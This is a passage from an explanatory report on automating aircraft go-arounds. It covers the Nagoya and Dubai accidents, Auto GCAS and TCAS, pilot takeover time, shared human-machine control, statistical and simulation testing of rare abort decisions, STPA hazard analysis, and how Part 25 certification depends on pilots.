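with speeds in metres per second. An aircraft can therefore climb briefly with its engines at idle, so a positive climb did not show that the go-around was working.

The captain pushed the levers forward by hand about 15 seconds after starting the go-around. The engines did not have time to build up enough thrust, and the aircraft hit the runway three seconds later. Everyone on board survived, but an exploding fuel tank killed a firefighter.

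AeroInside's *Emirates B773 at Dubai on Aug 3rd 2016* reports that the investigators found the crew had not effectively monitored their instruments. The investigators also blamed reliance on automation and a lack of training in go-arounds from close to the runway, according to Arabian Business' *Investigation reveals cause of 2016 Emirates plane crash in Dubai*. The captain had flown Airbus aircraft, whose thrust levers work differently under automatic thrust, but SKYbrary notes that the investigators found no evidence that this difference contributed to the crash.

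The pilots could have seen the problem by looking at the thrust levers or engine instruments, but they were busy with the rest of the procedure and had to notice that something had not happened. The first warning about the failing climb, a voice saying "don't sink", came just as the captain pushed the levers forward. A spoken warning of "no go-around thrust" when he pressed the switch could have saved most of those 15 seconds.

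### Auto GCAS: waiting until the last moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control from a fighter pilot who is about to hit the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes how the system combines the aircraft's position and performance with a digital terrain map. If the system predicts a collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It does this without the pilot's permission because the pilot may be distracted, disoriented or unconscious.

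Thuloweit explains in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that the system predicts the path the aircraft would follow during a recovery and begins the manoeuvre when that path touches the terrain profile. Until then, the pilot can fly low or dive steeply without interference.

A rough calculation shows how late an automatic system can take control and still prevent a crash. Suppose a jet is diving at 30 degrees at 400 knots, or 206 metres per second, and takes one second to roll upright. During that second it descends 103 metres. A 5 g pull leaves roughly 4 g to curve the path upwards, so the radius of the curve is 206² ÷ (4 × 9.81), or about 1,080 metres. The jet loses another 1,080 × (1 − cos 30°), or about 145 metres, before it levels out. The system would therefore have to act at about 248 metres (810 feet), 2.4 seconds before impact. A real system would need to act somewhat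 earlier to allow for errors in its map and position.

Waiting this long should limit nuisance activations, in which the system takes over although the pilot was about to recover. Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter units, said in 2016 that the system had to activate only when necessary, and that tests had included 1,670 automatic pull-ups. The record of saves shows that the system works when pilots need it, but none of the published accounts cited here gives the rate of nuisance activations in service.

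Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both totals are undated and probably out of date. Lockheed Martin's page still describes an installation due in 2020 as a future plan, while Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows technicians maintaining F-16 units in March 2026.

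Flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024) in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*. The laboratory claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of those deaths.

The pilot can override the system, although Lockheed Martin does not explain how. In one of the saves, a student who had passed out woke during the automatic recovery and pulled harder. His input added to the system's, whereas the pilots at Nagoya were working against their aircraft's automation.

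Airliners can't simply use Auto GCAS's rule to order a go-around, because every landing is a flight path that meets the ground. The system would also have to assess whether the runway was clear and the approach acceptable, which Auto GCAS does not have to do. Developers are, however, extending automatic manoeuvres to other threats. Defense One (2026) reports that an experimental fighter evaded a simulated missile without pilot action.

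### Avoiding other aircraft

When TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, advises a climb or descent, the pilots normally fly the manoeuvre themselves. On some Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can fly it, and the pilots can take over if they disagree.

Automatic flying saves reaction time. Suppose an advisory comes 25 seconds before two aircraft are closest and calls for a climb of 1,500 feet a minute. A pilot who takes the full 5 seconds allowed to respond climbs for 20 seconds and gains 500 feet, while an autopilot that responds at once gains 625 feet. These figures ignore the time needed to reach the full climb rate.

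Obeying the advisory also matters because the other aircraft's advisory depends on it. When two aircraft both have TCAS, the systems coordinate so that one climbs and the other descends. On 1 July 2002, two such aircraft collided over southern Germany after both crews descended. One crew was following its advisory. The other had received an advisory to climb but followed a controller's earlier instruction to descend.

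Inagaki uses this accident to show how risky it is to do the opposite of a coordinated advisory. The accident is a strong reason to have the autopilot fly the advisory, since a crew told to climb would then have to disconnect the autopilot deliberately to descend. But the crew should still be able to disconnect it, because the collision avoidance system can't avoid an aircraft whose position it doesn't receive, and a climb could take them towards one.

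Fighters have a fully automatic equivalent, Auto ACAS, which Lockheed Martin and the US government combined with Auto GCAS. Lockheed Martin describes its use in training exercises, where aircraft often fly close together on purpose. As with ground avoidance, a system that acted too early would interfere with the exercise.

### How long it takes to take over

Pilots can disconnect an autopilot in about a second, but it can take them much longer to understand the state of the aircraft they have just taken over. At Nagoya, the captain had the controls for nine seconds before he decided to go around, and he apparently never learned what position the stabiliser was in.

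Another accident that Inagaki describes followed a similar pattern. In 1985, an engine failed on a Boeing 747 cruising at 41,000 feet near San Francisco. The autopilot compensated by lowering the left wing while the pilots concentrated on their falling airspeed. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled to the right and dived. He regained control at 9,500 feet. The crew survived because they had enough height to recover, but such an abrupt takeover would have been fatal on approach.

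In 1994, Airbus was testing how the A330's autopilot handled a go-around with one engine out. The autopilot had calculated its climb to 2,000 feet while both engines were working and the aircraft was climbing at 6,000 feet a minute. After the crew reduced one engine to idle, the aircraft could climb at only 2,000 feet a minute. The autopilot kept raising the nose to follow the climb it had calculated, in a mode that did not limit pitch. The pilots saw that something was wrong but could not work out what the autopilot was doing. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the nose was more than 31 degrees up and it was too late to recover.

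These cases suggest that designers should measure takeover time to the pilot's first correct action, rather than to the press of the disconnect button. At Dubai, that action took about 15 seconds, although the captain was already flying by hand. A fixed allowance such as the AHMIIAS co-pilot's 5 seconds may suit a simple question about a sensor, but it is weak evidence of how fast a pilot can diagnose an unusual aircraft state. Accident reports are also a poor basis for estimating average takeover time, because they rarely include crews who took over successfully.

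One remedy is to warn the pilot before the autopilot runs out of options. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, tested a measure called capacity for manoeuvre, in work dating from 2019. It shows how much movement a control has left. For a control input u with a limit of u_max, it is

c = 1 − |u| ÷ u_max

A control at 90% of its limit has a capacity of 0.1. In one arrangement, the pilot watched this value and took over when it became too low. In another, the autopilot kept flying after a simulated failure, and the pilot supplied two estimates for its calculations.

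Eraslan and colleagues report that using capacity for manoeuvre led to smaller tracking errors and more remaining capacity. Their participants were one airline pilot and several university students, so the results may not apply to a typical crew. But the idea fits Nagoya well, where the stabiliser was near its nose-up limit and the elevator near its nose-down limit. A display of remaining capacity would have shown the danger even if the flight path still looked manageable.

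### Combining the pilot's and the machine's inputs

In blended control, the human and the machine influence the controls at the same time. In one method, the machine applies force to a shared stick or steering wheel, and the human can overcome that force by pushing harder. Eraslan and colleagues discuss this method but did not test it, because they knew of no evidence that it helped with severe failures.

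Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a co-pilot that used a different method. The co-pilot learned by trial and error to estimate the value of each available action, meaning how well things were likely to turn out afterwards. It did not always take the best action. It discarded the poor ones and chose whichever remaining action was closest to the human's input. If Q(a) is the value of action a above that of the worst action, the co-pilot could take a only if

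Q(a) ≥ (1 − α) × Q(best action)

The setting α ranged from 0, where the co-pilot always took the action it estimated to be best, to 1, where the human had full control. At α = 0.6, for example, if the best action had an estimated value of 10, the co-pilot would accept a human input valued at 5 but replace one valued at 3.

Twelve people used this co-pilot in *Lunar Lander*, a computer game in which the player must land a spacecraft between two flags. The co-pilot could fly but did not know where the flags were. Each participant succeeded more often and crashed less often with the co-pilot than alone, but each pair still crashed more often than the co-pilot did by itself. Some participants found the co-pilot inconsistent and thought it slowed the descent too much.

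A trial with a real drone had only four participants, who had to land it on a pad with its camera facing a particular object, such as a red chair. The co-pilot knew where the pad was but not which object to face. Again, the teams succeeded more often than the co-pilot alone but also crashed more often. Crashes included landing off the pad and flying out of bounds. Compared with the participants alone, the teams succeeded more often and crashed less often.

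The co-pilot's success rate was low partly because, by design, it lacked information it needed to succeed. The drone trial also hardly tested blending, because the participant and the co-pilot traded control through a very simple handover. Whenever a participant pressed a key, α was 1 and the drone did exactly what the person asked, and when they let go, α was 0 and the co-pilot flew. Participants typically turned the camera first and then left the landing to the co-pilot.

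The extra crashes are unsurprising because the co-pilot could not reject a bad command. A lower α might have prevented some of them, but it could also have stopped participants from aiming the camera. Limiting a pilot's inputs in an aircraft would likewise prevent some mistakes but risk blocking a critical input.

Blending the pilot's control inputs with the automated system's is also badly suited to a go-around. If the pilot tries to land while the system commands a climb, the combined input could leave the aircraft flying level over the runway as it loses speed. The more recent HARVIS and AHMIIAS assistants avoided this problem by advising or waiting for commands instead of mixing their inputs with the pilot's.

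### Rules for designing an override

A common design rule is that one unmistakable action should cancel the automation. The Nagoya accident supports this rule, because pushing the control wheel was the natural way to override the autopilot, and it worked in most modes but not in the one engaged at the time. The Dubai accident suggests that the action should also work in every state, or that the system should alert the pilots when it fails. Pushing the thrust levers forward by hand would have worked there whether or not the wheels had touched the runway. The action also has to be hard to perform by accident. The Nagoya investigators found that the go-around lever was positioned where pilots could trigger it during normal use of the throttles.

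The machine should also show what mode it is in and how it is affecting the aircraft, and an alert should sound if a command has no effect. The crew at Nagoya crashed even though the captain knew that the aircraft was in go-around mode and warned the first officer about it twice. They had no clear sign of what the mode was doing to the stabiliser. At Dubai, the mode display didn't change when the captain pressed the switch, and neither pilot noticed.

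Pilots also need enough time to respond, but only if safety depends on their response. Auto GCAS gives pilots almost none in its final seconds, which is acceptable because it completes the recovery without them. When an automatic landing system hands control to the pilot at 50 feet, safety does depend on the pilot's response. If the pilot can't realistically take over in the time left, the system needs a safe way to finish the landing or go around by itself.

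The last moment for an override is harder to define. Suppose an airliner descending at 12.3 feet per second has to avoid a vehicle 15 feet tall at its touchdown point. The reaction takes 2 seconds, and the airliner then curves upwards at 0.15 g. It loses about 25 feet during the reaction and 16 feet while stopping the descent, so the go-around has to start by about 56 feet, roughly 4.5 seconds before touchdown. The reaction and pull-up values are invented for illustration, but a machine could make the same calculation with measured values and call for a go-around before the limit.

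The pilot's power to cancel an automatic go-around also needs a limit, because a pilot who cancels one has to land on whatever runway is left, with the engines at high thrust and perhaps the flaps already partly retracted. The simplest rule is to complete any go-around that has begun, even by mistake. Under this rule, the accidental touch of a lever at Nagoya would have led to an unnecessary but probably routine go-around. The rule needs an exception for a go-around that the aircraft cannot safely fly, for example because an engine has failed to respond. In that case the pilot should be able to disconnect the automatic system completely and land, rather than have to hold the thrust levers back by hand, since one could slip.

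## Simulating and testing rare, time-critical decisions

A rule such as "complete every go-around that has begun" is hard to test because the situations in which it matters are rare and last only seconds. A crew could fly for a whole career without seeing a vehicle on the runway as their aircraft descends through 100 feet. Engineers therefore rely on statistics, simulation, hazard analysis and trials with pilots.

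### How many trials are enough

Suppose a system completes N independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ N

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The approximation fails when N is very small, so the first two rows below use the exact formula.

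| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | One in a million |

Garmin Autoland's only landing in a real emergency belongs in the first row. Reaching the 3 million landings in the last row would take a test aircraft about 82 years at 100 landings a day, and a single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million.

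The trials also have to represent real operations. Three million landings in calm air would not show how the system copes with gusts.

For an abort decision, a tester can save most of this effort by splitting the problem in two. Take the invented rate used earlier, one blocked runway in 10,000 approaches. Three million random approaches would include about 300 blocked runways, and the other 2,999,700 would reveal nothing about whether the machine detects them. The tester could simulate only the 300. If the machine aborted every time, its miss rate would be below 1% with 95% confidence, and

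1/10,000 × 1% = one in a million

The shortcut works only if the 1 in 10,000 figure is right, and that figure has to come from airport records. The 300 cases must also vary as much as real ones do, from a fuel truck at noon to an unlit tug in rain. Measuring the rate of needless go-arounds requires a separate set of ordinary approaches. About 3,000 without a needless go-around would put that rate below one in 1,000.

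### Simulated landings and test flights

Regulators accept a combination of simulation and flight testing for automatic landing systems. EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022) lists the outcomes that a manufacturer must show to be sufficiently unlikely:

- touching down less than 60 metres past the threshold
- touching down more than 823 metres past it, where the touchdown-zone lights end
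- landing with the outer wheels more than 21 metres from the centreline, which on a standard 45-metre runway is 1.5 metres from the edge
- exceeding the load that the structure is designed to carry
- banking steeply enough to endanger the aircraft

Manufacturers have long aimed to keep the average chance of exceeding each touchdown limit to about one in a million per landing, across the conditions the aircraft will meet. They can't fly 3 million landings to test this. In an earlier edition of the standard, EASA asked for an analysis, for example by simulation, that covers reasonable combinations of flap setting, weight, centre of gravity, wind, ILS quality and equipment tolerances. Test flights then check that the simulation matches the aircraft. If the system works only within certain limits, such as a maximum crosswind, the manufacturer must establish those limits.

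The FAA's *AC 20-191* (2026), issued on 20 May, contains the current American criteria for airborne systems used for takeoff, precision approach, landing and rollout in low visibility. The FAA derived it from two older circulars and added lessons from certifying landing systems that use satellite navigation corrected by a ground station.

An invented example shows why test flights alone are not enough. Suppose an aircraft's touchdown distances past the threshold are normally distributed, with a mean of 400 metres and a standard deviation of 72 metres. The 60-metre limit is then 4.7 standard deviations below the mean, and the aircraft would land short of it about once in a million landings. But 100 test landings would estimate the standard deviation only to within about 14%. If the true value were 82 metres, short landings would be about 15 times as common. The test flights would not reveal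 this difference, because none of them would be likely to touch down near the limit.

Simulation can produce the extreme cases, although 3 million detailed runs take a lot of computing. Engineers can reduce the number by approaching the rare event in steps. They run 1,000 landings, keep the worst tenth, start new runs from similar conditions, and again keep the worst tenth. Six steps reach a probability of 0.1⁶, or one in a million, with about 6,000 runs. The estimate depends heavily on how well the model represents the worst gusts, for which there is the least flight data.

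All of this tests how accurately the system lands, but not whether anybody recognises that the landing should stop. The ten or so test go-arounds that manufacturers fly don't test that recognition either, and ten successes would rule out only a failure rate above 26%.

### Simulating who does what and when

An abort can also fail because the right person was busy. Work Models that Compute (WMC) is a framework for simulating such problems. Johnson's *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, the final report of a Georgia Tech project for NASA that ran from 2006 to 2010, describes how WMC represents work as actions that read and change shared resources. For example, the action "control airspeed" reads the airspeed and changes it. The designer assigns each action to the pilot or the automation, and WMC then runs the actions in chronological order alongside a model of the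 flight.

Dividing work between the pilot and the autopilot creates additional work. For example, if the autopilot controls the speed but the pilot remains responsible for it, WMC adds an action for the pilot to check the speed. The designer can also limit how much the pilot can do at once.

Johnson applied this to an airliner's arrival and approach, with four allocations from highly automated to mostly manual. The pilot had one of three working styles, which differed in what the pilot monitored and when, and one of three workload limits. The four scenarios included a late clearance to descend and an unexpected tailwind. This gave 144 combinations (4 × 3 × 3 × 4), far more than a team could try with airline crews.

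An invented example shows what such a model can find near the runway. The pilot plans to check the runway 12 seconds before touchdown, and the check takes 2 seconds. If there is a vehicle, the pilot can order a go-around with 10 seconds left. Now suppose a controller's message arrives 13 seconds before touchdown and takes 8 seconds to answer. The check then starts with 5 seconds left and ends with 3. That is too late for the 15-foot vehicle in the earlier example, which required a decision at least 4.5 seconds before touchdown, even though nobody made an error and each task took its normal time. The remedy is to let the check interrupt the radio call.

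Amy Pritchett's group at Penn State found a similar pattern on a larger scale when it used WMC to simulate a day of cookie deliveries by small electric drones. Remote supervisors oversaw 5 aircraft making 60 flights. One drone had a degraded battery and, if nobody noticed, would eventually take off without enough energy to finish its flight.

Neogi and colleagues report that no form of monitoring they tried was perfect. Accuracy varied with who had which information and when they checked. Monitoring also gave the team more tasks and more information to pass around. When the workload rose, agents postponed checks until it was too late for them to help. Unlike a postponed delivery, a skipped check usually goes unnoticed as long as nothing is wrong. Airline CRM protects against this by making certain checks compulsory, and the researchers suggest that new kinds of operation may need an equivalent.

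While the project was under way, Villa and Pritchett also published a paper on this problem, *Computational Modeling of Monitoring within Human-Autonomy Teams with Distributed Information* (2022). For landing, the finding about information matters most. Even a conscientious pilot who can't see the controller's ground radar can't use it to cross-check a machine's report that the runway is clear.

The drone results still come from simulated agents whose abilities the researchers specified. IJtsma and Hargis (2025) acknowledge this limit in *A Graph-Based Conceptual Modeling Framework to Design for Human–Robot Coordination*, which presents a newer toolkit that builds on similar earlier work. Their model counts coordination itself as work, such as the effort an operator spends keeping track of a robot's battery. They intend it for comparing early designs, not for verification or validation. The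 same caution applies to WMC. It can show that a proposed division of tasks leaves the pilot no time to check the runway, but a schedule that works in the model may not work in a cockpit.

### Comparing divisions of work for a lunar landing

In her MIT master's thesis, *Human-Automation Task Allocation in Lunar Landing*, Wen (2011) compared divisions of work in simulation and then ran an experiment with people. The spacecraft started 500 feet above a patch of lunar terrain 180 metres square. The three tasks were to decide whether to trust an automatic system's three suggested landing points, choose a point, and fly there. Each task could go to either the human or the machine, which gave eight allocations.

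The simulated human misjudged distances, reacted late and could attend to the descent rate or the horizontal movement, but not both. Wen drew these weaknesses at random for each of 20 runs per allocation, or 160 in total. The best result came when the automation accepted its own suggestions as trustworthy, the human chose among them, and the automation flew. Landings under this allocation were closest to the chosen point. They also used less fuel than those under the next-best allocations, but the difference was not significant.

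The result offers only limited support for leaving judgement to people and control to machines, because it depends on one map. The fully automatic version chose the same point and flew the same path in all 20 runs, so the comparison includes only one example of its judgement. The simulated human considered fuel when choosing a point, while the machine took the top-ranked suggestion. The versions could rank differently on other terrain, or if the machine weighed fuel differently. Wen presents the results as a demonstration of the method.

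The human experiment was narrower in scope. Eleven people with no flying experience each completed 68 trials, choosing a landing point near a place of interest at the edge of dangerous ground. On some trials they knew they would have to fly by hand, and on others there was only a 25% chance of it. They adjusted their choices for the likelihood of flying by hand and for how far their landings tended to miss. They adjusted more fully when they saw past errors plotted on a screen than when they had to remember their own landings.

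Of the 154 landings flown by hand, 30 ended in the dangerous area, and in 37 the craft was moving sideways or forwards too fast at touchdown. These results don't test the simulation's ranking of the eight allocations, because the participants never tried them. The experiment did show that people change their plan according to who they expect to fly, which the simulation didn't include. A pilot who expects the machine to handle a go-around might similarly continue an approach for longer.

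In *System Design Considerations for Human-Automation Function Allocation During Lunar Landing*, Chua (2013) ran three experiments with people, one of them with NASA's Astronaut Office, and built her model from the strategies they used. She then checked it against the experimental results and on 1,000 randomly generated landings. A model based on observed strategies is more believable than one with assumed weaknesses, but matching the experiments that supplied its rules is an easier test than predicting what a new group of astronauts would do.

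### How a go-around could come too late

None of these simulations can include a danger until somebody has thought of it. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from Nancy Leveson's group at MIT, is a systematic way of looking for dangers. The analyst draws the people and machines that control the aircraft, lists the commands each can give, and asks how each command could be unsafe:

| How the command is unsafe | Example with an automatic go-around |
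|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The machine stays silent although a vehicle is on the runway |
| It is wrong in the circumstances | The machine orders a go-around after the pilot has deployed reverse thrust |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The machine orders a go-around when the aircraft can no longer clear the vehicle |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The machine stops the climb before the aircraft is clear of obstacles |

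The analyst then looks for ways each case could arise. For the late command, suppose a vehicle enters the runway 10 seconds before touchdown. The sensor takes 1 second to detect it. The software waits another 2 seconds for a second detection to avoid false alarms, then gives the pilot 3 seconds to object to preserve the pilot's authority. The command comes 4 seconds before touchdown, half a second after the last safe moment in the earlier example.

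Two sensible safeguards, which separate teams may have added for separate reasons, together use up the available time. An analysis of broken parts would miss this problem because no component has failed. The resulting requirement is that when a vehicle appears 10 seconds before touchdown, the delays must total no more than 5.5 seconds. The designer might meet it by removing the pilot's veto below a certain height.

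In NASA's recent programme, the MIT group extended the method to teams. They looked for gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority, and for combinations of commands that are unsafe together even if each is reasonable alone. In a go-around, a gap would occur if the pilot and the machine each waited for the other to act. At Nagoya, authority overlapped when the pilot and autopilot worked against each other.

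The number of combinations grows quickly. If a pilot, a machine and a controller can each order a go-around on time, order it late, cancel it or do nothing, there are 4³ = 64 cases. The MIT method groups similar cases and uses software to sort through them. Neogi and colleagues report that the group also reviewed 101 interactions in existing and proposed aerospace systems. The proposed systems tended to involve more complicated teamwork, such as authority that shifts during the operation. The sample came mostly from research papers on teaming, so it may exaggerate this trend.

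STPA does not estimate how often a late go-around would happen, and analysts still depend on rules of thumb to work out the causes. STPA may be most useful for supplying scenarios for the simulator.

### Searching for failures automatically

Adaptive stress testing automates part of the search for failures. Engineers used it on prototypes of ACAS X, the collision-avoidance system designed to succeed TCAS. A search algorithm controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as gusts, sensor errors and pilot delays, and learns from each run how to bring the system closer to failure. It earns a higher score for failures that require only likely disturbances.

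For disturbances x₁ to x_T, measured in standard deviations from normal, the search looks for a failure that maximises

log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(x_T)

where p is the probability density of each disturbance. If the disturbances are normally distributed, each one lowers the total by x² ÷ 2. Suppose that, over four seconds of an approach, a single gust of 4 standard deviations would cause a crash, and so would four in a row of 1 standard deviation. The first sequence costs 8 and the second 2, so the second is e⁶, or about 400, times more likely. Testers who tried only violent gusts would find the first and miss the one that matters more.

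The method suits an automatic go-around. The search could look for the most likely way for an approach to pass every check at 300 feet and still end beside the runway, or for noise in the speed reading to trigger a needless abort at 40 feet. After the designers fix a fault, they can run the search again.

But a search that finds no failures does not provide a failure rate. The 3 ÷ N rule does not apply, because the runs are neither random nor independent. The algorithm can also vary only what the engineers let it vary, so if the simulation has no vehicles on the runway, the search will never put one there.

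### Testing a camera-based landing system

A camera could guide an aircraft to a runway that has no instrument landing system, and could also help detect obstacles. Software finds the runway's edges in the image and calculates the aircraft's position from their shape. Developers test the software on recorded approaches, on computer-generated images and finally in flight.

The number of images in such a test can be very misleading, because neighbouring images are nearly identical. Glare that hides the runway in one will probably hide it in the next hundred. A camera taking 30 images a second records 1,200 during the last 40 seconds of an approach, so 2,500 approaches produce 3 million images. If the software finds the runway in all of them, its failure rate may seem to be below one in a million. But the independent trials are at best the approaches, which gives an upper bound of 3 ÷ 2,500,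 or about one in 830. Even that is too optimistic if all the approaches were flown to one airport on a few sunny days.

A test also needs to record how early the camera detects a problem. Suppose it has a 60-degree field of view and is 2,000 pixels wide, so that each pixel covers about 0.03 degrees. On a three-degree approach, a vehicle 2.5 metres wide at the touchdown point would look like this:

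| Height | Time left | Distance to vehicle | Width in image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ft | 81 s | 5.8 km | 0.8 pixels |
| 500 ft | 40 s | 2.9 km | 1.6 pixels |
| 200 ft | 16 s | 1.2 km | 4 pixels |
| 100 ft | 8 s | 0.6 km | 8 pixels |

If the software can recognise a vehicle only when it is at least 8 pixels wide, it cannot do so until 8 seconds before touchdown. A developer could truthfully report near-perfect recognition on pictures taken from 50 feet, where the vehicle is 16 pixels wide, even though most of the time for a go-around would have passed by then. A second camera with the same number of pixels but a narrower, 15-degree view would help, because the vehicle would be 8 pixels wide at about 400 feet, half a minute before touchdown.

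Developers can easily add fog, darkness or a truck to computer-generated images, and they know exactly where the runway is in each one. But the images may leave out a dirty lens or an old runway marking that shows through the paint. SafeTeam's predictor caught only 24% of unstable approaches at an unfamiliar airline, which is a reason to test runway-detection software at airports that supplied no training images. The test should also include parallel taxiways and straight roads, because software that never misses a runway may mistake these for runways.

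### How pilots behave in a simulator

Testing a system that gives pilots any part in the decision eventually requires pilots, but crews in a simulator expect trouble. In the FAA and NASA trial of simpler go-around rules, crews went around on 54% of approaches, compared with about 0.4% on US airline flights. The disturbances that the researchers added explain much of the gap, but a crew that has just flown several go-arounds is also more prepared to fly another.

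That readiness can distort the choice of who should have authority. In the earlier invented example, the pilot took a median of 4.2 seconds to react and caught 29% of unsafe landings with 3 seconds left, and the machine became the better choice below 84 feet. If expecting trouble halved the pilot's reaction time in the simulator, the pilot would appear to catch 72%, and the changeover would drop to about 42 feet. A designer who trusted the simulator would then leave the decision with the pilot from 84 feet down to about 42 feet, where the machine should have it.

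Researchers can reduce the problem by hiding one unexpected event in an otherwise dull session and counting only each pilot's first response. Each pilot then provides only one trial, so a study needs many pilots. Even if 20 out of 20 pilots responded correctly, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%.

Startle is harder to reproduce, since the pilot knows that a crash will do no harm. Simulators also can't fully recreate the physical sensations. A moving simulator imitates steady acceleration by tilting the cabin back, using the same illusion that leads pilots to push the nose down in a real go-around. But if the cabin tilted quickly enough to match a burst of full thrust, the pilot would feel the rotation. A crew that copes well in a simulator may therefore have experienced only a weak version of the illusion.

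### Hazards that nobody included

At Dubai, the go-around switch had no effect because the wheels had briefly touched the runway. Testers could have flown successful go-arounds from 200, 100 and 50 feet without discovering that a crew might press the switch just after an unnoticed touchdown. To find the problem, they would have needed a simulator with the correct switch logic, and they would have had to think of testing a touchdown that the pilots didn't feel.

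Researchers at Iowa State, who worked with the Penn State group, tried to make such omissions less likely with a method called STPA+, which Neogi and colleagues describe. Before anyone verifies a design model, STPA+ checks it for three sources of missing scenarios: wrong safety rules, a process model that excludes things that can happen, and a badly designed controller. The AHMIIAS flight template could be an example of the second, because it ruled out a brief GPS fault.

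No method will find every hazard, so Neogi and colleagues want operators to plan their data collection to catch problems before they cause accidents or even near misses. Some problems would show up much sooner than others. In a fleet of 100 aircraft that each make 1,000 landings a year, a machine that needlessly aborts one landing in 1,000 would do so about 100 times in the first year. If it misses a necessary abort once in a million landings, the first miss would take ten years on average to occur. Operators would learn more by also recording every approach on which the machine and the pilot disagreed, including those that ended in a normal landing.

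## Certification and the two-pilot standard

Before a manufacturer can sell a new type of airliner, a regulator has to agree that the design meets the airworthiness rules. The main US rules are in Part 25 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and EASA's CS-25 closely resembles them. Both sets of rules limit how often equipment may fail, and many of the limits depend on pilots noticing a failure and dealing with it. For a machine to decide on a go-around with one pilot on board, or none, the designer has to replace that part of the pilots' work.

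### Severity classes and failure probabilities

Section 25.1309 covers equipment failures. Engineers list the ways a system could fail, work out how each failure would affect the aircraft and the people in it, and assign each failure a severity class. More severe failures must be rarer. The limits below come from the FAA's guidance on the rule and are averages per flight hour.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability |
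|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margin, or slightly more work for the crew | No strict limit |
| Major | Much smaller safety margin, or significantly more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew can no longer do their tasks reliably, or a few people suffer serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

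A single failure must also never cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The first three classes depend partly on the crew's workload, so engineers would have to redefine them for an aircraft without a crew.

These probabilities suit parts that break or wear out. But software makes the same mistake whenever the same conditions arise, and nobody can predict how often that will be. Engineers therefore give each piece of software a level from A to E, based on the worst failure it could contribute to. Level A requires the most thorough reviews and tests.

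Two documents from the standards body SAE describe the whole process. ARP4754B covers the development of aircraft and their systems, and ARP4761A covers the safety assessment. Neogi and colleagues explain that regulators recognise these practices as a way to comply with 25.1309. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (June 2026) adds advice on parts of the process that engineers may find unclear.

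### Where the rules rely on a pilot

Section 25.1309 requires aircraft systems to alert the crew to dangerous failures so that the crew can correct them. Under ARP4761A, analysts must describe how each failure would affect the crew and how they expect the crew to respond. FAA guidance lets them assume the crew will take an action if it requires no exceptional skill or strength and does not interfere with other safety tasks. Analysts may therefore classify a failure that would destroy an unattended aircraft as major rather than catastrophic, because they can count on a pilot to step in.

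Another rule, 25.1302, concerns the crew's use of the equipment. The equipment must behave in a way that is "predictable and unambiguous" and let the crew intervene "in a manner appropriate to the task". As far as practicable, it must also let skilled pilots manage the errors that people can be expected to make with it. The autopilot at Nagoya, whose response to a push on the control wheel depended on its mode, would be hard to defend under this rule. The rule less clearly excludes an automatic go-around that the pilot can't cancel near the ground, because a designer could claim that no intervention is appropriate there.

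Neogi and colleagues point out that all these requirements treat the aircraft as a tool of pilots who are responsible for its safety. Assumptions about what those pilots will do can be badly wrong. In 2018 and 2019, 346 people died in two Boeing 737 MAX accidents after a faulty sensor reading led a flight-control function to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had assumed that crews would recognise and counter the problem in time.

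After those accidents, regulators asked SAE's safety-assessment and human-factors committees to improve how the process deals with crew behaviour. Manufacturers test crew responses by their own methods, for example in simulators, but the industry has no well-established guide to validating them or to the evidence an assessment needs. An SAE subcommittee has begun drafting reports on the subject. The lack of a guide may do little harm where decades of airline experience show how crews respond. No such experience exists for a pilot working with an autonomous co-pilot, so researchers would have to measure the responses.

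### A needed go-around that nobody commands

Suppose an airliner has a system that monitors the runway and commands a go-around if the runway is blocked. The hazard is that a vehicle is on the runway and the system fails to command one.

An analyst could reasonably expect two pilots watching the runway to see the vehicle and go around. The system would then be a backup, and losing it might be a major failure. Without pilots, the aircraft would hit the vehicle, so losing the system would be a catastrophic failure.

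| | Two pilots watching | No pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Expected response | Crew see the vehicle and go around | None |
| Likely class | Major | Catastrophic |
| Limit per flight hour | System fails once in 100,000 | Aircraft lands on a blocked runway once in a billion |
| Could one broken camera cause the hazard? | Acceptable | Not acceptable |

The limit for the aircraft without pilots can be turned into a detection rate. Assume that flights last an hour and that one runway in 10,000 is blocked, the invented rate used earlier. The share of blocked runways that the system may miss is

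(1 ÷ 1,000,000,000) ÷ (1 ÷ 10,000) = 1 in 100,000

By the 3 ÷ N rule, the system would have to pass about 300,000 varied tests with blocked runways and never miss one.

The hypothetical pilot in the earlier example missed 14% of unsafe landings with 8 seconds to act. If that figure applied to blocked runways, the machine's limit would be 14,000 times stricter than the pilot's performance. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because controllers clear most vehicles in time and pilots often see the rest earlier. But the rule still has a problem, because it treats the same mistake differently depending on who makes it. Engineers leave a pilot's failure to see a vehicle out of the 25.1309 calculation because it isn't an equipment failure, but they have to include a machine's failure to see it, with a limit of one in a billion.

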